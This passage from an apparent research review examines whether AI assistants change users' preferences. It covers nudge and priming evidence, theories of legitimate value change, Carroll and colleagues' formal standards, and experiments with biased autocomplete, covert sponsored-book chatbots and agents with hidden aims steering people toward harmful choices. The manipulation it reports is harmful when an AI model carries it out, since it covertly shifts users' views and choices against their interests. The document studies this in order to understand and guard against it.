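| Academic journals | 8.7 percentage points | 33.4% |
| Government nudge units | 1.4 percentage points | 8.0% |

They estimate that about 70 percent of the gap comes from journals selecting successful trials, a problem that small samples make worse. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

A rise of 1.4 points on a base of 17.5 percent corresponds to a d of about 0.05, close to the corrected average of 0.04. Two different methods therefore indicate that a typical nudge does very little. The large samples also show clearly that the government nudges had some effect, which the reanalysis could not establish.

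These averages don't settle how strong defaults are, because government units mostly tested changes to letters, emails and similar messages. Few of their trials changed what happens when a person does nothing. An assistant that lists one option first and carries it out unless the user objects is closer to an opt-out organ register than to a reworded letter. Sceptics can fairly reply that such a default may still leave the user's preferences unchanged.

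### Sales techniques and advertising

Sceptics can add that the techniques professional persuaders use don't do much better. The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request to make people more likely to grant a larger one. Three meta-analyses from the 1980s found an average correlation of about 0.17 between using the technique and compliance, so it explains about 3 percent of the differences in whether people comply. In one of them, by Beaman and colleagues, nearly half the studies found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. The low-ball technique, which gets agreement first and then worsens the terms, had a similar correlation of 0.16 in a meta-analysis by Burger and Caputo (2015).

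The door-in-the-face technique involves making a request large enough that people refuse it, then making a smaller one. Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the original study and found that 51 percent of people agreed to the smaller request, compared with 34 percent of those who heard only that request. The 17-point gain is not negligible, but a meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues (2012) found that the technique gets more people to agree without significantly increasing the number who follow through. If a system were trained on what people say, those agreements would still count as successes.

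Political advertising has even less effect. Coppock and colleagues (2020) analysed 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 participants, and found that the average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

Some kinds of social influence replicate well. In Asch's conformity experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time after everyone else in the room had given it, and Franzen and Mader reproduced that rate in 2023. But that pressure was obvious to everyone in the room, and the sceptics' argument is about influence that people don't notice. On the whole, the effects that replicate best are ones that people can see.

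Repetition is the most awkward exception to the argument that these influences are too weak to matter. People rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, and a meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimates the effect size at 0.39 to 0.53. Prior knowledge gives little protection, and a weaker effect remains a month later. These findings concern beliefs about facts, so they do not directly show that repetition changes what people want. But a woman who has repeatedly read that group walks are tiring may start to believe it and plan her weekends accordingly.

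### How the theorists can answer

One answer is that some people may respond strongly even when the average effect is small. For nudges this is partly true, since a rise of 1.4 percentage points means that at least 14 people in every thousand acted differently because of the nudge. But a trial that observes each person once cannot show whether the same people would respond again, so it cannot identify a susceptible type. Maier and colleagues found variation between studies, which may reflect differences between nudges more than differences between people.

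Priming's near-zero average effect could hide strong responders only if some people responded in one direction and others in the opposite one. Walking times should then vary more among people who saw the prime than among those who did not. In the first Brussels experiment, the standard deviation was 2.15 seconds for people who saw the prime and 1.11 seconds for the others. But a few unusually slow walkers would produce the same numbers, and the second experiment showed no comparable gap. Strong responders may still exist, but nobody has demonstrated them in this research.

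Theorists also say that a system that adapts to one person, unlike a fixed list of words, can drop the cues that fail and repeat the ones that work. The finding about experimenters' expectations gives this some support, since a responsive person seems to have influenced people more than the words did. But the system has to find out which cues work, and weak effects take a lot of data to detect. A conventional test needs about 24,000 decisions to reliably detect a rise from 17.5 to 18.9 percent, which would take the woman 65 years at one decision a day. Detecting a cue that moved her from 50 to 60 percent would take about 780 decisions, or a little over two years.

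These figures are only a guide, because a learning algorithm can act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept. They suggest that a system could learn a person's strong susceptibilities from her own behaviour but would need data from many users to find the weak ones. A company with millions of users has that data. But if the system chose cues for her because they work on average, their expected effect would be the small average that the sceptics cite, unless it also learned which kinds of user respond to which cues. Only experiments with AI systems themselves can show how much adapting to users increases the effect.

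The theorists have a stronger argument when they rely on framing instead of priming. Suppose two of the six friends in the woman's walking group are busy. The assistant can truthfully write "four of your friends can come" or "two of your friends can't make it", with no hidden cue in either. If the second wording makes her more likely to stay at home, an assistant that gains from film requests has a reason to prefer it. Framing experiments support the claim that wording can influence choices, although the size of the effect will depend on the choice.

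On Knobe's account, though, framing selects one of the intuitions the woman already has and leaves her preferences unchanged, so the other wording would bring back her old answer. An assistant could keep her indoors for a year this way without changing how much she likes walking. Her tastes would change only if staying at home altered what she enjoys, as in the loop that Franklin and colleagues describe. Framing therefore gives the theorists an influence that works without priming, but they still need separate evidence that her preferences drift.

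The remaining reply is that even tiny effects matter if they accumulate. Most experiments on priming and nudges cannot test this because they measured one response to one cue. But repeating an influence doesn't guarantee that its effect will grow. A meta-analysis of simple repeated exposure by Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that people's liking for something rises with the first few encounters, peaks after 10 to 20 and then declines.

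## The view that preferences always change and only some changes are wrong

The third group of writers would not assume that anything had gone wrong even if the assistant really had changed what the woman wants. They think people have no fixed preferences for an AI system to protect, and they judge a change by whether it came about in an acceptable way.

### Why Ammann thinks values are malleable

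Nora Ammann, an alignment researcher, defends this view in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a 2023 series of posts. Her premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. She concludes that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. A workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, applies both duties to societies as well as individuals.

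The first premise needs the most defence. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one: Values are malleable*, describes several ways a person's values can change. Someone who gives up meat after coming to believe that animals matter morally has replaced a value. Someone who prizes courage and comes to prize compassion too has added one. Someone who thought honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true ones, has refined a value. In each case the person could have developed different values. If the outcome had been inevitable, a critic could say that the person had held the value all along.

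Ammann's main argument starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have no values about yet. Reliable contraception raised new questions about sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs may do the same for parenthood. To form any view on such things, people have to acquire a value they did not have before.

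A critic can reply that the value was latent all along. Ammann responds with the example of a child who hates violence, who might grow up to be a pacifist or to believe that only a strong state can keep the peace. If one of these outcomes was settled from the start and we can't tell which, the theory of latent values predicts nothing. If neither was settled, the child's values are malleable. A commenter suggests polling people at various ages, but a poll could not show whether a new answer had been latent.

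Another objection is that only shallow values change. A man who wants a yellow box because he thinks it contains chocolates will lose interest when he learns that it is empty, but he likes chocolate as much as before. Perhaps someone who learns to love poetry has only found another way to get pleasure, which he always wanted. Ammann replies that we can explain any change this way if we make the deeper value vague enough. Knowing that someone seeks pleasure, for example, doesn't tell us whether he will come to like jazz.

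That reply shows only that fixed fundamental values are hard to test for, so they may still exist. But the dispute about AI largely doesn't depend on whether they do. Even if the woman wanted contentment in January and still wants it in December, she has lost her interest in walking with her friends.

Ammann also relies on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard. Paul describes transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change people's values in ways they cannot fully foresee. Callard describes people who set out to acquire a value they only partly grasp, such as someone trying to develop a taste for haute cuisine.

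Parenthood also complicates the claim about unrecoverable drift. Many parents would refuse to have their old priorities back, and nobody else is trying to restore them. Their change is therefore unrecoverable, yet few of us think it needs correcting. Theorists who object to what happened to the woman must say what is wrong with it besides the fact that she won't go back.

### What makes a change permissible

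In political philosophy, legitimacy usually concerns how an institution gained its power and uses it, rather than whether each of its decisions is good. A standard for legitimate preference change could similarly focus on how the change came about. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, and think that any ethics of preference change has to take account of what people want for their own preferences.

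Some of these wants are meta-preferences, like the smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Others are what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences, which concern how a preference changes. The woman might be happy to like films and still object to having acquired the taste from remarks about rain.

Franklin and colleagues turn to existing accounts of autonomy for guidance on which methods people could reasonably object to. Colburn argues that subliminal influence is wrong because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The woman, who cannot name the day she changed her mind, seems to be a victim on Colburn's account. But few people can say where their taste in music came from either, and a rule against every preference of unknown origin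 would prohibit a large share of ordinary ones.

Other writers instead ask what a person would want under ideal conditions, with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues object that choosing these conditions already expresses a meta-preference for calm reflection, whereas some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, if someone faintly wishes to be more sociable but strongly prefers to spend weekends alone, that wish would not justify an assistant filling every weekend with group walks.

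Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to recommender systems, which choose what to show people. One author dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that changed his taste would benefit him. A guilty pleasure is the reverse case: someone enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin argue that we cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones by tracing their causes, since the recommender may cause both.

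One proposal is that a system could tell people how a recommendation might change their preferences and ask for their consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. To give such warnings, though, the system would have to predict how each item changes a person, which is the same ability it would need to manipulate that person.

### A decision process in which preferences can change

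*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts the problem in mathematical form. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts step by step. The model has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T that specifies how actions change the state, and a reward function R that scores each step. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

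Their extension, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes whatever affects how the person rates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition rule becomes

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability that action a, taken in state s when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change how the person scores everything that follows. She may also rate the same past step differently from before, so someone has to choose which θ does the scoring.

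If one policy is best under every θ the person could reach, the choice of which θ to judge by makes no difference. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous. In their main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob gives 10 points to each step in which he is left alone and −100 to each step in which he is shown the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. A single step without them turns him back.

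Suppose the system runs for five steps. The four most obvious standards give these totals.

| Standard | Whose preferences score each step | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Bob's at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Current | Bob's at that step | 50 | 300 |
| Final | Bob's at the end | 50 | 500 |
| Natural | Those Bob would have had at that step without the system | 50 | −500 |

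A system that follows the current or final standard turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and one that follows the initial or natural standard leaves him alone. The initial and natural standards give the same result here only because his preferences would have stayed the same without the system.

Existing training methods resemble some of these standards, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the comparison requires simplifying assumptions. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the current standard. RLHF can resemble the final standard, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgement. A system that learns someone's preferences once and then pursues them for a long time follows the initial standard.

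### How each standard fails

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the initial standard, which looks good in his original example, keeps him one. If he changed his mind by chance, the system would do best by that standard if it changed his mind back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask to stay that way.

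The initial standard can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. By the initial standard, his assistant should talk him into poetry and keep him there, although he would score every step at −10. The same is true under the natural standard, because without the assistant he would have gone on longing to be a poet. Under the final standard, the assistant keeps him writing until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he longs to be a poet again when he judges the outcome.

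The current standard gives the right result for the poet, since his assistant leaves him alone. But it adds up scores from different versions of a person as if they used the same scale. Suppose someone's present self gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the self that results from influence gives them 25 and 20. Both selves would rather be left alone, but the influenced self scores everything 20 points higher. A system that maximises the running total will therefore influence the person at every step but the last. A developer who looked only at the woman's excellent ratings in December would make a similar mistake.

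The natural standard is also hard to apply in practice, because someone has to say what would have happened without the system. Ashton and Franklin criticise an earlier proposal, which Carroll also worked on, that treated a preference change as natural if random recommendations would have led to it. In one example, Carroll and colleagues count showing the kind of ordinary news that users upvote as doing nothing, and they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. It is just as unclear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that has to list some option first.

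Carroll and colleagues examine four other standards. The privileged standard relies on one set of preferences that someone has declared correct, so applying it requires the judgement that a standard is meant to provide. The myopic standard counts only effects one step ahead. A system following it would leave the original Bob alone but would show clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. The constrained standard forbids any departure from how preferences would have developed naturally, which in most of the examples leaves the system unable to do anything.

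The last standard, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total as scored by θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must therefore expect to do at least as well with the system as without it. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version without making it worse for another.

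The standard permits only inaction in Bob's case, but it allows more for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor's present self and both possible future selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But it may also choose which one, and a system could therefore meet the standard while deciding who a person becomes, like the parent in Armstrong and colleagues' example who settles whether a child becomes a banker or a doctor.

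Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight standards either tend to permit unwanted influence or are too averse to risk. Their examples are deliberately simple, with made-up scores, and they say that readers may disagree with them about which influence is unwanted. Still, even a simple counterexample is enough to show that a standard doesn't work everywhere. The examples don't show how often the standards would fail in practice.

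Their most telling example changes Bob's story but keeps every score and transition the same. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Many people would side with the original Bob but with the energised Diana, and no formula that uses only the scores and transitions can give both answers. The difference must lie in something the model leaves out, perhaps in how the influence works, which is where Ammann and Franklin and colleagues would look.

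In a later response, *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that a system held to this standard would probably often do nothing, because doing nothing always counts as unambiguously desirable. They would rather let a system influence people within limits, with meta-preferences constraining which policies it may follow. One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back from the end of the period, not much prefer another course that was readily available. They mention that a designer could instead require endorsement over a longer window, but the basic constraint relies on the person's judgment at the end, and the woman with the assistant would satisfy it in December.

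### If meta-preferences drift too

A meta-preference can correct drift only while the person still holds it. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness might change that wish too. They concede that a recommender could target people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with their approval. They say it is unknown how easy this would be.

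Appealing to higher-level preferences doesn't help much. Ashton and Franklin allow meta-preferences about meta-preferences, without limit, but nothing guarantees that the higher levels are harder to change. Somebody also has to find out what those preferences are, and Franklin and colleagues note that how people resolve conflicts between their preferences often depends on how someone presents the issue. If someone asks the woman what sort of person she wants to be, her answer may likewise depend on the question's wording and order.

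So meta-preferences cannot serve as a fixed point, but they may still be useful if they change more slowly than the preferences they govern. Suppose that by June the woman has come to prefer staying in but still wishes she were sociable. That wish gives her a reason to ask the assistant for something different. She loses her own motive for going back only when the wish has gone too. If it fades over ten years instead of one, she or a friend has much more time to notice.

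### Judging the process

One reply is to judge a change in preferences by how it came about rather than by where it ended. A court can set aside a will because somebody improperly pressured the person who signed it, without deciding who deserved the money. Similarly, an investigator who found that the assistant had exaggerated the chance of rain could object without deciding whether the woman's January or December preferences were the true ones.

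An investigator who examines an AI system's suggestions one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, even over a whole year. To detect drift in preferences, a standard that judges how preferences change has to apply to the whole series and require investigators to find out why the suggestions leaned in one direction.

This view also needs a criterion for fair influence. An obvious one is that the person directs the change herself, but this leaves hard cases, such as someone who freely signs an agreement binding her future self, who may then object to it. Another possible criterion is that the woman approves of the methods used to influence her. But her approval may change along with her other preferences, so an investigator would have to decide whether to use her standards from January or December.

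### Asking at more than one time

Another reply is to require that people endorse an influence from several points in time. Carroll and colleagues trace a dispute about this in the case of nudges. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objects that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it, so he requires them to judge it beneficial both before and after. Each time, they judge it overall, and may give some weight to what they value at other times. Carroll and colleagues think unambiguous desirability generalises his test to long sequences of actions and every self a person could become.

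The woman's change would probably fail Pettigrew's test. If somebody had told her in January that she would find her friends tiring by December, she would presumably have objected. But the test detects this only if the gap between the two judgements is long enough. Suppose someone asks her every Sunday whether she approves of how her tastes have changed over the past week. So little changes in a week that she might say yes 52 times, and so gradually approve a change she would have refused if she had seen it whole.

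Asking in January is also difficult, because whoever describes December to her has to choose between "more restful weekends" and "losing touch with your friends", and both may be accurate. As Paul argues about transformative experiences, some changes are also hard to judge beforehand, however well somebody describes them. The test would also rule out some changes that most people welcome. A contented bigot would not agree in advance to become tolerant, and tired Diana would turn down the personal trainer.

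A designer could therefore treat a conflict between the woman's January and December answers as a reason to examine how she got from one to the other, even though the conflict doesn't establish which answer is right.

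## Do AI suggestions move people who do not notice?

Nobody can examine how a preference shifted until someone notices the shift. The first demonstration that biased AI writing assistants can shift opinions came from Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, some alone and others with an assistant set up to argue for or against. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

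### Two experiments with autocomplete

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another had an autocomplete tool that suggested phrases of about 24 words favouring testing, which people could accept with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the tool. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide its purpose.

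People who used the tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote unaided. That is nearly ten times the average effect of a political advertisement in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, though those measured ratings of candidates rather than opinions about testing. The tool also moved people more than the list did, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole effect. The comparison is imperfect because people read the list once before they started, while the tool kept offering text as they wrote.

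About 30 percent of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their answers shifted too. This is weaker evidence than the main result because, although the researchers decided who got the tool, participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. Those who accepted none may have differed from the rest to begin with. For instance, someone who already had plenty to say in favour of testing would have had little use for help.

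The second experiment dealt with this problem by recording people's opinions weeks beforehand. Its 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. Their opinions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had expected the warning to work, because similar warnings help people resist misinformation.

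Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

Some of the users who denied being influenced may have been right. If a quarter of the users had moved by two points and the rest had not moved, the average shift would still be half a point, and three quarters of the users could truthfully say they had not changed. To show that people missed a change in themselves, researchers have to compare each person's denial with that same person's shift.

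Four of the six people who wrote the 2026 paper also worked on the 2023 one, which is another reason for caution. The autocomplete experiments were much more rigorous than the walking study, with preregistered plans and hundreds of people per group. But given the failed replications in priming research, a team with no stake in the result should still repeat them.

### How writing changes the writer

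Williams-Ceci offered Dolan several possible explanations. People may have adjusted their survey answers to match the essay they had just written. They may have inferred their own opinion from the essay, much as they would infer a stranger's. Or the suggestions may have made arguments for one side come to mind more easily. The first explanation would change what people report without necessarily changing what they think, and the same doubt applies to the reporters survey. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

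In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, then played each writer's session back and asked what she had been thinking at each step. When a writer paused for even a second or two, the assistant suggested a finished sentence, and she began judging that sentence instead of looking for her own. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This differs from the usual account of writing, in which a person first searches her memory for something to say and then puts it into words.

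Many writers accepted a suggested sentence if they broadly agreed with it, or if it didn't contradict anything they meant to say. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a run of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". People then edited the text to sound more like themselves and added examples from their own lives, but kept the assistant's idea. Two came to trust the assistant enough to press the tab key before reading the whole sentence. Others resisted, and one typed fast so that suggestions wouldn't have time to appear. But people who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so it still determined what they wrote about.

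Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31 percent of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner. This fits the interviewees' accounts of spending their time judging suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97, and the odds that it appeared in the text people typed themselves by 1.65. If one in five essays would have mentioned loneliness anyway, these factors would bring the share to about 50 percent for the whole text and 29 percent for the writer's own words.

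The assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so part of this link must come from the writers influencing the suggestions. A person who brings up loneliness, for example, gets suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is not strictly causal. But they assigned people at random to a positive assistant, a critical one or none, and the three groups wrote about noticeably different topics. What the writers had in mind beforehand can't explain that difference.

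Bhat and colleagues connect their findings to research on self-persuasion, which suggests that arguments people produce or elaborate themselves influence them more than arguments they receive. A writer who adds her own story to a claim the AI suggested helps persuade herself of it.

Neither mechanism is priming in the strict sense. Someone who comes to believe what she has written is responding to her own essay, which she remembers writing. The switch from recalling ideas to judging offered ones is closer to priming, since an idea may stay easy to recall after it has left the screen, and Bhat and colleagues cite priming research on this point. But a suggestion about addiction gives the writer a reason to think badly of social media, and she reads it and decides whether she agrees, whereas the word "Florida" gave Bargh's students no reason to walk slowly. The writer may miss only the connection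 between the suggestion and the answer she gives in a survey a few minutes later. The failed replications of social priming are therefore a poor reason to doubt the autocomplete results, which don't support social priming either.

### Drafts that people approve

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary AI assistants in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, whereas the assistants in the experiments above were biased on purpose. In their main study, 1,501 people in Britain each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT produced another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or full text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in just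 over half of those, the reason they gave was that it expressed their opinion better.

Other people then rated the writers based on their paragraphs, without knowing which ones had involved AI. On scales from 0 to 100, AI help made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they would not want an AI to make them look more extreme. Röttger and colleagues then warned a new group of writers, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or preferred the AI text. But these warnings were general, like the notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. A specific warning that showed writers where the AI had overstated their views in their own paragraphs might do better, but the study didn't test one.

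A more elaborate fix did cut the added extremity by about half, from 7.4 points to 3.4. For each request, the researchers generated several drafts and used a model trained on the earlier ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's stance. But with this fix, writers preferred the AI version only 48.8 percent of the time, down from 58.9 percent, probably because the milder drafts also sounded less confident and less clear.

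Röttger and colleagues measured how writers looked to readers, not whether the writers themselves became more extreme. Together with the autocomplete results, though, their findings suggest how an ordinary assistant could change someone. A woman who signs a reply slightly more hesitant than she feels may later take it as evidence of how she felt. Nobody has yet followed the same people through both steps.

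### Choosing a book

The claim that AI can influence people without their noticing also covers what they choose. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 528 people chose between two Haruki Murakami novels after chatting for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant was instructed to favour one of the novels without lying. By comparing groups steered in opposite directions, Werner and colleagues estimated that 36 percent of people would have picked the other book if the assistant had favoured it. But the purchase was hypothetical, and the researchers had selected two books that few participants would have strong feelings about.

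In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and told them they would receive the one they chose. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time. The shopping assistant was one of five current AI models. The detection score in the table is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

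| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

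What the chatbot said about the books made a large difference, while putting a book first made little, as the sceptics would expect from the research on nudges. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly and briefly. The models chose these tactics themselves during each conversation, so the link may not be causal. Still, the woman's assistant would be doing something similar if it mentioned the chance of rain whenever she asked about a walk. Going by these figures, its remarks would matter more than the order of its list.

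A chatbot that had to hide its efforts to sell sponsored books persuaded about a third fewer people than one that didn't have to, but it still sold those books at twice the rate expected by chance.

At the end, participants could swap their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people. But since more than 60 percent of every group preferred the dollar, the result could also mean that most participants didn't care much which book they got, and it is much easier to steer people between two things they barely want than to change what they want. When participants learned which books the shop had promoted, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

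### Advice against a person's interests

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with higher, though hypothetical, stakes. The 233 participants considered dilemmas about money or relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options, talked to an AI agent and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. Two manipulative agents had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and one of them also had a list of psychological tactics.

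With the manipulative agents, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of the financial cases, roughly twice the rate with the neutral agent. (The paper gives the neutral agent's rate as 28.3 percent in one place and 35.8 percent in another.) In the relationship cases, the rates were about 42 percent with the manipulative agents and 12.8 percent with the neutral one. The psychological tactics made no difference to these rates. Apparently an AI model with an aim needs no special training in manipulation to pursue it, at least where people have nothing real to lose.

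Most participants still called the agents helpful. In the financial cases, 86.8 percent described the plain manipulative agent that way, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral one.

### What people failed to notice

Researchers describe the participants in these experiments as unaware, but they asked about different kinds of awareness. A participant may not notice that the suggestions lean one way or that her own view has changed, or she may not suspect that anyone means to steer her.

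| Study | What the researchers asked or recorded | What that measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced | Seeing the bias | About three quarters said they were |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Whether the assistant had influenced the person | Seeing one's own change | Most said it had not |
| Bhat and colleagues | Interviews during a replay of the session | Seeing one's own change | Writers felt in control, though a few recognised a shift |
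| Salvi and colleagues | Whether there was any bias or promotional steering | Seeing the bias, and partly suspecting intent | 22.3% said yes, or 14.6% when the chatbot hid its aim |
| Werner and colleagues | Whether the assistant was trying to influence the choice | Suspecting intent | 38.8% missed it |
| Sabour and colleagues | Unprompted remarks about hidden motives | Suspecting intent | 8.1% to 28.9% made one |

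Bhat and colleagues add that users in the 2023 experiment often failed to notice the assistant's influence on them. Röttger and colleagues told some writers about likely distortions and observed whether they behaved differently.

The figures from Sabour and colleagues are the hardest to interpret because they never asked participants whether they suspected anything, and someone who doesn't volunteer a suspicion may still have one. Werner and colleagues did ask, and offered two pounds for correct answers, but the question itself was a hint. They had also told everyone at the start that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. It is striking that nearly four in ten still missed the steering, though most people caught it.

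Some reports of bias may be false alarms. Judging from the published scores, around 10 to 12 percent of people reported bias in the two groups where Salvi and colleagues' shop changed only the order of the books, and those people were not very good at saying which books it favoured. The rate was barely higher, at 14.6 percent, among people who used the chatbot that hid its aim. But many of those who reported bias in that group could name the promoted books, so they weren't just guessing.

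Seeing the bias and suspecting intent matter less to the argument about drift than one might think, because neither protected people much. Warnings about biased autocomplete had no measurable effect. Labels and a warning lowered the sales of sponsored books by about 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Murakami experiment, people who had noticed the steering still tended to choose the book the assistant favoured. People can see a suggestion, and even know that it is slanted, without being able to tell how far it has moved them. It is therefore less reassuring than it sounds that, as sceptics observe, the influences that replicate best are ones people can see.

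To object, the woman would have to notice that she had changed, and noticing this kind of change is what these experiments measured least well. They asked people a general question about influence, but people cannot know what they would otherwise have thought, so their answers are weak evidence.

### Persuasion in plain view

An AI system may not need to hide anything to change people's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first study, people in Britain rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The human partners included members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the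 topics, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift compared with a chat on a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second study after about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply in a given time. In a later study, AI also raised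 more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to 12.5 points on a 100-point scale. The biased autocomplete tool therefore moved people about as far as an AI that openly argued with them for a quarter of an hour. The match is rough because the topics, participants and comparison groups differed, but it suggests that unnoticed influence isn't necessarily weak.

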